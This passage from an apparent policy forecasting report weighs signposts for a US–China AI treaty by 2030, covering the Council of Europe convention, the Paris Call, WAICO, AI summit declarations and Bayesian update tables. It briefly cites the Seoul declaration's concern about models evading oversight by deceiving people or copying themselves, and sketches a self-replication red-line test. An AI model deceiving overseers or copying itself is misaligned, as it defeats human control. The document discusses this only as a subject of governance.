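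AI risk has no standard measure. The scientists' red line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage is "serious", and their red line on weapons depends on how much help is too much. Even a precisely defined limit would be hard to test. Suppose a treaty banned any model that more than doubled novices' success at a harmless laboratory task, from 10% to above 20%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 5 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it. The 95% margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the model might have no effect or might be well over the limit. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin falls to about 7 points. The trial would then show that the model helps, but not whether it exceeds the limit.

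Training compute is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. The two expert groups have helped show that governments need a threshold, but they have done less to provide one.

### What the next reports could change

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for the UN dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Another warning from scientists should hardly change the forecast.

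A change in the American position would be more useful evidence. If the United States has a 40% chance of backing an international assessment by the end of 2027 when an agreement is coming by 2030, and a 20% chance when no agreement is coming, its backing would raise a 5% estimate of an agreement by 2030 to about 10%. Continued refusal would lower the estimate to 3.8%.

The strongest sign would be a joint request from the United States and China for scientists to propose a threshold, as the UN General Assembly asked the IPCC to help design a convention. If the chance of such a request is 20% when an agreement is coming and 3% when one is not, a request would raise the estimate from 5% to 26%, and its absence would lower it only to 4.2%. The request could simply be for a common definition of loss of control that makes clear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies.

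## Agreements made without the United States or China

Other governments can make rules for AI without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a threshold. Since 2024 they have signed several texts that at least one of the two countries has not joined, and supporters hope these will help bring about an agreement that includes both. The table compares four such texts as of December 2026.

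| | Council of Europe convention | Paris Call | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU has ratified | Nine countries and nine companies | 29 countries, including China | 24 signatories, led by the United States |
| Legal force | Treaty, binding once in force on those that ratify | None | Treaty that creates an organisation | None |
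| Main duties | Protect human rights and assess risks | Develop common tests, share alerts, keep a way to shut models down | Cooperate on AI development and governance | Cooperate on supply chains |
| Enforcement | National oversight bodies and reports to other members | None | None announced | None |
| Status | Four ratifications short of taking effect | Open to new signatories | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 | Membership growing, customs pilot planned |

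### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the AI convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States but not China. It requires governments to respect human rights and democracy when they or their contractors use AI, to assess the risks, and to offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

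The convention exempts much of what a treaty on frontier AI would limit. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development before a system's release, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore train a powerful model for its intelligence services without breaching the convention.

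Each member also chooses how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. On 15 May 2026, the EU became the first to ratify the convention (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratifying required little change from the EU, since the AI Act was already law. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months that summer.

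The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needs ratification by three members and one other signatory. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the start date would be 1 May.

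Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have signed the convention and could bring it into force by themselves. Together they have fewer than 600,000 people and no frontier developer. Ratification by Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would matter more. Even then, the convention would hardly limit frontier AI because of its exemptions, so its entry into force should not count as the outcome being forecast.

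### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list, was not on the second.

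The versions also differ slightly in wording. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, but the declaration does not describe how verification would work.

The developers make the most specific promise. They commit to keeping mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

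Other promises are easier to avoid keeping. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The declaration also has no deadlines, so a signatory that has done nothing can always say it is still working on its promises.

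The United States did not sign, but Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue with China, took part in the discussions. This is mildly encouraging, though taking part did not commit him to anything.

### Two groups that each leave out a rival

WAICO probably has 29 member countries, and reports that give 28 appear to leave out China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives 29 and says that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Asia Times wrote that China had formed partnerships with 28 nations, which is the same total if China is the 29th. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which also comes to 28.

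The agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Its reported aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". They do not include limiting or inspecting models. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents WAICO as a response to the Global South's call. Many of its members may have joined for training, computing power and cheap models, which they would want whether or not anyone limited frontier AI.

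Pax Silica began in December 2025 as a declaration on supply chains, and ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department plans to fund three projects with between $1 million and $50 million each. In June, the department previewed the design of a platform that would record the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. A chip registry for an AI treaty would need similar records, but this platform is meant to help trade within an American-led group, and China would have little reason to trust it.

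The two groups could make a wider agreement harder. If WAICO and Pax Silica adopted incompatible methods for testing models or tracking chips, negotiators would later have to reconcile them. But the groups overlap, since Kazakhstan belongs to both. Rival blocs can also make treaties with each other, as NATO and Warsaw Pact countries did on nuclear tests and missiles during the Cold War. If two such groups had a 60% chance of forming by 2026 in futures with an agreement by 2030 that includes the United States and China, and a 70% chance in futures without one, their existence would lower a 5% estimate of such an agreement to 4.3%.

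### What middle powers want, and what they could withhold

Middle powers are countries with some weight in the world economy but no prospect of matching the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Their main joint proposal on AI came from Finland and Norway in September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for three things:

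- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

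Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the first version on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day, and *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) reported 26 by 25 September, with neither the United States nor China among them.

The institution is the most ambitious part of the proposal, but a promise to "explore" it is easy to make. A draft charter or an offer to fund the institution would be a better sign. Norway has at least planned some further work on frontier AI safety, which will be its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

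Middle powers host little of the world's AI computing power, so their leverage has to come from what the United States and China need from them.

**Chips** give these countries their strongest position. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. But ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and several key suppliers are already in Pax Silica. An embargo would also affect only new chips, not those already in use.

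The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. But a developer can avoid the rules by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-interpreting models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Developers have already collected most of the public internet, so refusing them more text would do little. Health records and industrial data are harder to replace, but they matter more for particular products than for a frontier model's general ability.

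Democracies can't easily stop AI researchers from leaving, but they can compete for them with money and visas. Britain could also set conditions on the research Google DeepMind does in London, though if they were strict, Google might move the work to California.

Middle powers could probably use these advantages to get developers to accept testing and report incidents, which would cost them little compared with losing European customers. Limits on training would cost developers far more, and the countries that supply chips would have to defy Washington together to impose them. Threatening to cut off American chipmakers would also be risky for a country whose hospitals and offices run on American AI. The Nordic and Baltic ministers who heard Norway's plans adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few digital providers.

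### The landmine and nuclear weapons bans

Two earlier treaties test the idea that willing countries can start and the leading powers will follow.

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. They finished on time by avoiding the usual UN disarmament forum, where one country can block a decision, and 122 governments signed in December 1997. Britain and France joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never have.

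Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. Legal trade in the mines almost ended. China says it has cut its stockpile to below five million, from an estimated 110 million. In 2014 the United States promised not to use the mines outside the Korean peninsula. The treaty does not explain all of these changes, because the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992.

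Some of these changes did not last. President Trump cancelled the American promise in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, where Russia had used them on a large scale. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The leaders of Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the September call on frontier AI within a year of their countries leaving the mine ban.

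The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had similar support at the start. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, have not joined, and have continued to modernise their arsenals. No NATO member has joined either. Campaigners can now cite the treaty when they urge banks and pension funds not to invest in nuclear weapons, but some funds had excluded them years before the treaty.

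The difference probably lies in how much the weapons matter to the countries that have them. Generals could replace landmines with other weapons without losing much, whereas nuclear-armed governments believe that their survival may depend on their arsenals. Frontier AI looks closer to nuclear weapons. In July Trump said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," according to Asia Times. But private companies develop frontier AI and sell it to customers in almost every country, so middle powers have commercial leverage over it that they never had over nuclear missiles.

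Neither treaty brought in the United States, Russia or China. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to assume that a middle-power agreement would make the United States and China much more likely to join one.

### How rules could reach countries that have not agreed to them

Rules can also spread without new members through **market access**, when a company finds it cheaper to follow one country's rules everywhere than to make a separate product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $9 billion a year in countries that require outside tests. If the tests cost $1 billion, it will comply and may as well use the results everywhere. If those countries also demanded a training limit that would cost it $20 billion in lost sales worldwide, it would leave those markets. Market rules also have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally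 or builds for an army.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. But the United States was in the protocol from the start. To put similar pressure on outsiders, an AI group without the United States or China would have to refuse the best models, which would hurt its own economy first.

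**Copied laws** can spread without threats. Brazil in 2018 and China in 2021 adopted privacy laws that resemble the EU's, and New York's law on frontier AI resembles California's. Copying is promising for definitions, incident reports and testing methods, because a government can adopt them without appearing to give in to a rival. If Washington and Beijing separately copied the same definition of a serious incident, their negotiators would have one less thing to settle. Governments are less likely to copy a limit on their own best models, since a country that did so alone would fall behind.

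**Stigma** helped the landmine campaign because photographs of injured children made the harm easy to understand. Campaigners would struggle to attach the same shame to a general-purpose technology that more than a billion people use. They might do better to target particular practices, such as hiding a serious incident or releasing a model without outside tests. Companies would have reason to care, because customers and staff can leave, but stigma would do little to stop a secret government project.

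Market access and copied law could therefore spread the testing and reporting rules that a treaty would need, but none of the three routes looks strong enough to impose limits on frontier training.

### What to count

The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress. The convention has 21 signatories, 26 countries backed the September call and nine backed the Paris Call. That adds up to 56, but Canada and Norway are each counted three times. Neither country has ratified the convention, which is the only one of the three that could bind them.

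The table gives illustrative chances and starts from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030 that includes the United States and China.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Paris Call reaches 30 countries | 70% | 68% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| The Council of Europe convention takes effect | 65% | 60% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
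| Middle powers commit at least $100 million to a joint testing body | 30% | 15% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| That body's inspectors examine an unreleased American or Chinese model | 12% | 3% | 17% | 4.6% |
| The United States or China ratifies a treaty written by middle powers that limits frontier AI | 8% | 0.5% | 46% | 4.6% |

A budget is better evidence of commitment than a signature because governments have to give up other spending to fund it. It is stronger evidence if it pays for people who can test models, since WAICO could spend as much on conferences and a headquarters in Shanghai. Inspections would be stronger evidence still, because a developer, and probably its government, would have to let the inspectors in.

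Ratification matters most when it restricts a developer. Britain could ratify the convention without changing how Google DeepMind trains its models. If Britain ratified a treaty that covered unreleased models, Google would have to accept the limits or move the work out of Britain, and the US government would have to decide whether to object.

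## The agendas of AI summits and of the United Nations

The United States and China have also discussed AI in much larger meetings, including a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The summits' titles have been a poor guide to what governments later agreed to do, so the change in titles from safety to action and then to impact is weak evidence that governments were losing interest in limits.

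| Summit | Stated emphasis | Catastrophic risk in the final text | Main commitments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety | Named | Study the risks together and meet again | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Named in detail | Propose thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | Absent | Public-interest AI, studies of energy and jobs | Did not sign | Signed |
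| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact and access | Absent | Voluntary guides and shared resources | Signed | Signed |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Innovation and trust | No text yet | None yet | – | – |

### From "catastrophic harm" to "security aspects"

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised only to study the risks together, develop policies that could differ between countries, and meet again in 2024. An official account on the UK Parliament's website lists two results that are more tangible: the expert report that Bengio chairs and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the world's first.

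The ministers' statement from Seoul, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was more specific and described two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. The model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The Korea Times (2024) noted that the Seoul summit also added innovation and inclusion as goals.

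The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the only risks the signatories promise to address are those to "information integrity". They praise the earlier summits' work on safety, but their own projects concern public-interest AI, energy use and the job market.

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". One sentence closely resembles a line from the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's "potential risks". In the New Delhi version, they wrote that deepening their understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" "remains important".

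Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second priority brings back the word "safe" but mentions only the use of AI, while the Bletchley text also covered how companies design and develop models. The Swiss government chose these priorities in August 2026, so the agenda had returned only partly to safety a month after the attack on Hugging Face. The government left the plan open to new developments and could still add frontier risks.

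### Hosts, drafts and the need for consensus

A host chooses a summit's title long before the guests have agreed on anything, and has its own reasons for hosting. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, hoped that a summit would strengthen Switzerland's position as a research centre and draw attention to international law. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, to help shape the event. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Council promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. But participants in a consultation described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) repeatedly asked for more openness about how the organisers set it.

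Officials settle the text before the leaders arrive. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU governments discussed drafts of the Paris statement on three dates in January. They approved the final version four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The text that governments endorsed at New Delhi is almost word for word the draft of 10 February, preserved in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), even though the declaration came out a day later than expected, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.

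If Switzerland follows the Paris schedule, drafts will circulate among governments from about late May 2027, and a leaked draft would show forecasters most of what the summit will agree.

A text that needs consensus also gets weaker as more governments join. Suppose each signatory has an independent 3% chance of insisting that a sentence on catastrophic risk be removed from a draft, and one objection is enough to remove it. With n signatories, the sentence survives with probability 0.97<sup>n</sup>, which is 72% for the 11 signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration, 41% for the 29 at Bletchley and 6% for the 92 at New Delhi. A sentence that survived at Bletchley would therefore probably be gone by New Delhi, even if no government had changed its mind.

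In practice, governments' objections are not independent, and a government can refuse to sign instead of demanding a change, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Both later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Trump administration was in office for both summits, so it probably signed in 2026 more because the text was undemanding than because it had become more interested in international rules.

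China's position also did not follow the summits' titles. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which addressed catastrophic harm, and two later declarations that left the subject out. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, it made preventing loss of control a principle of its own AI safety framework. A forecaster who looked only at the summit declarations would have concluded that China's concern was fading.

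A note to the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. Changes in how the American and Chinese armed forces view limits on AI would therefore not appear in these summit texts.

### The G7 at Évian

The G7 includes the United States but not China. At Évian in June 2026, its leaders adopted nine declarations, according to Tanner and colleagues. The AI commitments they describe mainly protect children, for example by adapting a chatbot's language to the user's age and acting together against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. Governments can agree on such rules without slowing their leading developers, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether they would accept limits on frontier models.

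The leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel in September. The attack on Hugging Face, which came between Évian and the announcement, gave both governments a much stronger reason to want such a channel, so the Évian discussion may not have been an early sign of it.

### What governments asked of the UN dialogue

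Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four subjects on the agenda of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The others were the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight.

The organisers had consulted governments and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries to develop, test and use AI themselves.

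Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, and many cannot test the foreign models their citizens use. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). For a government that cannot test these models, a testing laboratory would serve both capacity building and safety, so the ranking does not prove that governments care little about risk.

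The UN's agenda suggests what a UN agreement would contain. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, and a majority that wants training and computing power will probably write them into any agreement. Including them could help a treaty gain members. From 1990 a fund under the Montreal Protocol paid developing countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. But those countries were also expected to cut their own use of the chemicals, whereas the countries that most need help with frontier AI are not the ones whose models a treaty would limit.

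The dialogue has no mandate to meet again after its New York session in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants found the Geneva session constructive but abstract. The participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also asked for support so every country could apply them.

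Accounts of the deadline differ slightly. allAfrica quotes Guterres asking governments to "begin discussions", whereas Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Governments could easily begin discussions by November 2027 without finishing a framework, so a forecaster should record which outcome would count as success.

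Even a finished framework would not count as the international agreement being forecast. Gill said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The General Assembly could adopt it by majority vote over American objections, which is how it appointed the scientific panel. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it.

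The Bridgetown summit's title included the word "safety" again, but its formal Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in her own remarks that a country buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A small state could ask for this in a contract without waiting for a treaty, although a developer could refuse to sell.

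Concern about AI has grown. Gill said that 135 leaders raised it at the General Assembly's main session in 2026, compared with three in 2017. By 20 November, 32 states had signed the call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, up from the 21 that Stanciuc reported on 22 September. President Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 leaders had signed the Paris Call, double the number of countries that had signed two weeks earlier. These figures are better evidence of a shift than a summit's title, but none of the signatures creates a legal duty.

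### Whether earlier agendas predicted commitments

The evidence is mixed on whether summits that stress catastrophic risk lead to more commitments than those that do not. The two that stressed it, Bletchley and Seoul, led to new institutions. Bletchley produced the expert report, and the leaders at Seoul endorsed the idea of a testing network, which began work that November. Sixteen companies also made safety promises at Seoul. But the governments' most demanding plan, to propose thresholds for severe risks, was missing from the summit text nine months later.

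Governments still made commitments after the summits turned away from safety. California passed its frontier AI law seven months after the Paris summit, and the United States and China announced their dialogue and incident channel seven months after the New Delhi summit. The hacking incidents of 2026 explain the US-China announcement much better than anything in the New Delhi declaration does. The Council of Europe's convention, the only treaty of the period to regulate AI systems, came from negotiations separate from the summits.

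Four summits are too few to prove that agendas have no influence. Agendas may affect which officials meet and what research governments fund, which could matter to an agreement years later. But a forecaster who raised the chance of a treaty after Bletchley and lowered it after New Delhi would have revised the forecast in the wrong direction just before the most active year of diplomacy so far.

### Changes in procedure that would matter more

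A negotiating mandate is a decision by governments that authorises a particular body to write a binding text. Governments gave one for the ozone protocol in March 1985 and signed the protocol two and a half years later. The General Assembly set up a negotiating committee for the climate convention in December 1990, and governments adopted the text 17 months later. At those speeds, a UN treaty on AI by the end of 2030 would need a mandate between mid-2028 and mid-2029. But a mandate does not guarantee a treaty. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and 30 years later it had no treaty. The United States and China could also negotiate without the UN, as three nuclear powers did for the 1963 test ban.

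A draft text with specific duties would let outsiders see where governments disagree. But talks can fail even with a complete draft, as the biological weapons talks did. The important sign is whether the United States and China are both proposing changes to the same document.

The summit series has no permanent secretariat. Switzerland will hand it to the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026)), and each host can drop its predecessor's unfinished work, as happened with the Seoul thresholds. Permanent staff could track and report on such promises. But a secretariat can also organise conferences for decades without producing an agreement, so creating one would be weaker evidence of a coming agreement than a mandate would be.

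Red lines would need definitions precise enough that two laboratories applying them would get the same answer. The Seoul summit's warning about models that copy themselves is a start. A usable version might forbid releasing any model that, in more than 5% of trials, copies itself to an outside server and keeps running for 24 hours (these figures are invented). Governments would also have to specify the test and who runs it.

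The chances below are illustrative and start from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Geneva summit's final text names catastrophic or severe risks | 60% | 45% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| UN members adopt a non-binding risk framework | 50% | 35% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
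| The summits or the UN dialogue get a permanent secretariat | 30% | 15% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| The United States and China work on the same draft text with specific duties | 35% | 5% | 27% | 3.5% |
| Both endorse a red line with a measurable definition | 20% | 2% | 34% | 4.1% |
| Both support a mandate to negotiate a binding text | 25% | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |

The first two events could easily happen together, because the New York dialogue and the Geneva summit are weeks apart and the same diplomats will prepare for both. The last three need the consent of both leading powers, but a summit can adopt a title without it.

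## Combining the signposts into one forecast

By December 2026, dozens of events had occurred under the nine signposts, and most justified only a small update to the forecast. The table compares the signposts. Its likelihood ratios are judgements about the kinds of events seen since 2023.

| Signpost | Cost to the sender | Ease of reversal | Direction | False alarms so far | Likelihood ratio (judgement) | Reason for the range |
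|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Low | Easy | Fairly clear | Several, including the 2024 Geneva talks | 1.0–1.5 | Security scares prompt similar statements without a treaty |
| Chip controls | Moderate | Easy for orders, hard for laws | Unclear | No AI talks within six months of two of the three relaxations | 0.8–1.3 | Lobbying, scandal and rare earths explain many decisions |
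| Joint testing with China | Low for benchmarks, high for unreleased models | Easy to stop, but secrets stay revealed | Clear | Too few cases | 1.0–1.6 | Sharing methods also spreads a country's own standards |
| Verification technology | Moderate | Hard, because knowledge lasts | Fairly clear | Years of research without talks on inspections | 1.0–1.3 | Research continues whether or not governments want a treaty |
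| American law | High once enacted | Easy for orders, hard for laws | Mixed | Many bills, no federal law | 0.9–1.2 | Domestic rules can prepare for a treaty or replace it |
| Company positions | Low for appeals, higher for pauses | Easy | Fairly clear | OpenAI's 2023 call for an international agency | 1.0–1.2 | Praising a distant treaty costs little |
| Scientific assessments | Low | Easy for governments to ignore | Fairly clear | Repeated warnings, no agreed limit | 1.0–1.1 | Reports appear on schedule in either future |
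| Agreements without the US or China | Low to moderate | Easy for declarations, slower for treaties | Mixed | Landmine and nuclear bans that the leading powers never joined | 0.9–1.1 | They may build support or harden rival groups |
| Summit agendas | Almost none | Easy for the next host | Unclear | The thresholds planned at Seoul | 1.0–1.3 | Hosts choose themes before governments agree on anything |

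No range reaches 2, because almost everything governments and companies have done so far would also make sense without a treaty. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by an American analyst who specialised in warnings of war, suggests recognising exceptions by asking how rare an event is and whether it has ever happened in a crisis that did not lead to war. For AI, an exchange of data-centre inspectors would pass this test.

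### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

One improvement in relations can produce several of the signposts, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying the top figures of all nine ranges gives a ratio of about 9, which would raise a 5% estimate to 33%. That would be correct only if the signposts were unrelated except through the treaty.

Suppose that a general thaw between the United States and China has a probability of 0.8 if a treaty is coming and 0.2 if none is. Each of three signposts appears with probability 0.7 in a thaw and 0.1 otherwise, and nothing but the thaw connects them. The chance of seeing any one signpost is then:

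**If a treaty is coming: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58**

**If none is: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22**

The ratio for one signpost is 0.58/0.22, or about 2.6. Multiplying three of these gives about 18. But the chance of seeing all three together is:

**If a treaty is coming: 0.8 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> + 0.2 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.275**

**If none is: 0.2 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> + 0.8 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.069**

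The correct ratio is therefore just under 4. The table shows how the two methods diverge from a starting estimate of 5%.

| Signposts seen | Ratio by multiplying | Estimate by multiplying | Correct ratio | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 2.6 | 12% | 2.6 | 12% |
| The first two | 7 | 27% | 3.7 | 16% |
| All three | 18 | 49% | Just under 4 | 17% |
| None of the three | 0.16 | 0.8% | 0.28 | 1.5% |

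Even a hundred such signposts could not push the ratio above 4, because they are evidence of a thaw, and a thaw is only four times as likely with a treaty as without one. The last row shows that multiplying the ratios also overstates the effect of bad news.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes the same effect with an example in which a large country threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. The ratio for the troop movement is close to 1, because by then the analyst already believes that the large country is at least applying heavy pressure, and it might move troops for that purpose alone. In hindsight, after an invasion, the movement looks like much stronger evidence of an attack than it was.

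The equivalent for AI is a thaw that produces no treaty. In the example, the first signpost raises the chance of a thaw in futures without a treaty from 20% to 64%, and the second raises it to 92%. The third signpost is then likely to appear with or without a treaty, so it barely changes the forecast.

### Which signposts share a cause

US–China relations affect leaders' statements, many chip decisions and any joint testing with China. When relations improve, all three may look encouraging in the same month.

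**Public alarm after AI incidents** affects American bills, companies' appeals, middle-power declarations and summit agendas. It also gives scientists' warnings a larger audience.

**Technical progress** affects verification tools and testing methods. It matters less for diplomacy in the short term, but it can change which limits governments can check.

Sorting events by cause reduces double counting but does not eliminate it, because these causes affect one another. For example, more capable models made the hacking incidents of 2026 possible, and those incidents gave Washington and Beijing a reason to talk.

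A rough way to combine the events is to count only the most informative one in each direction for each cause. For relations, the Washington summit's announcement (1.5) and the remote-access chip rule (about 0.9) give a combined ratio of 1.3. For public alarm, OpenAI's call for limits (1.13) and the White House accord (0.93) nearly cancel out. No technical event has a ratio far from 1. American distrust of multilateral bodies is a separate cause, and the refusal to back the scientific assessments gives it a ratio of 0.82.

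The product is about 1.1, which raises a 5% estimate to just under 6% and a 20% estimate to about 22%. An unusually busy year of diplomacy should therefore have changed the forecast very little, mainly because the strongest kinds of evidence have not appeared.

### Wanted and feasible

Grabo proposed five questions for judging whether a country would attack. Are its leaders committed to the goal? Could force achieve it? Do they have the necessary forces? Have their other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? She thought a single "no" made an attack less likely. In the 1969 border dispute between the Soviet Union and China, she could answer a firm "yes" only to the first question, and no Soviet attack followed.

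The questions adapt well to an AI agreement. Commitment and the lack of alternatives show whether governments want one. The other three questions concern feasibility: whether an agreement would reduce the danger, whether the parties could check compliance, and whether they could accept the risk of being cheated. Both governments still have alternatives to a treaty, including their incident channel and domestic rules.

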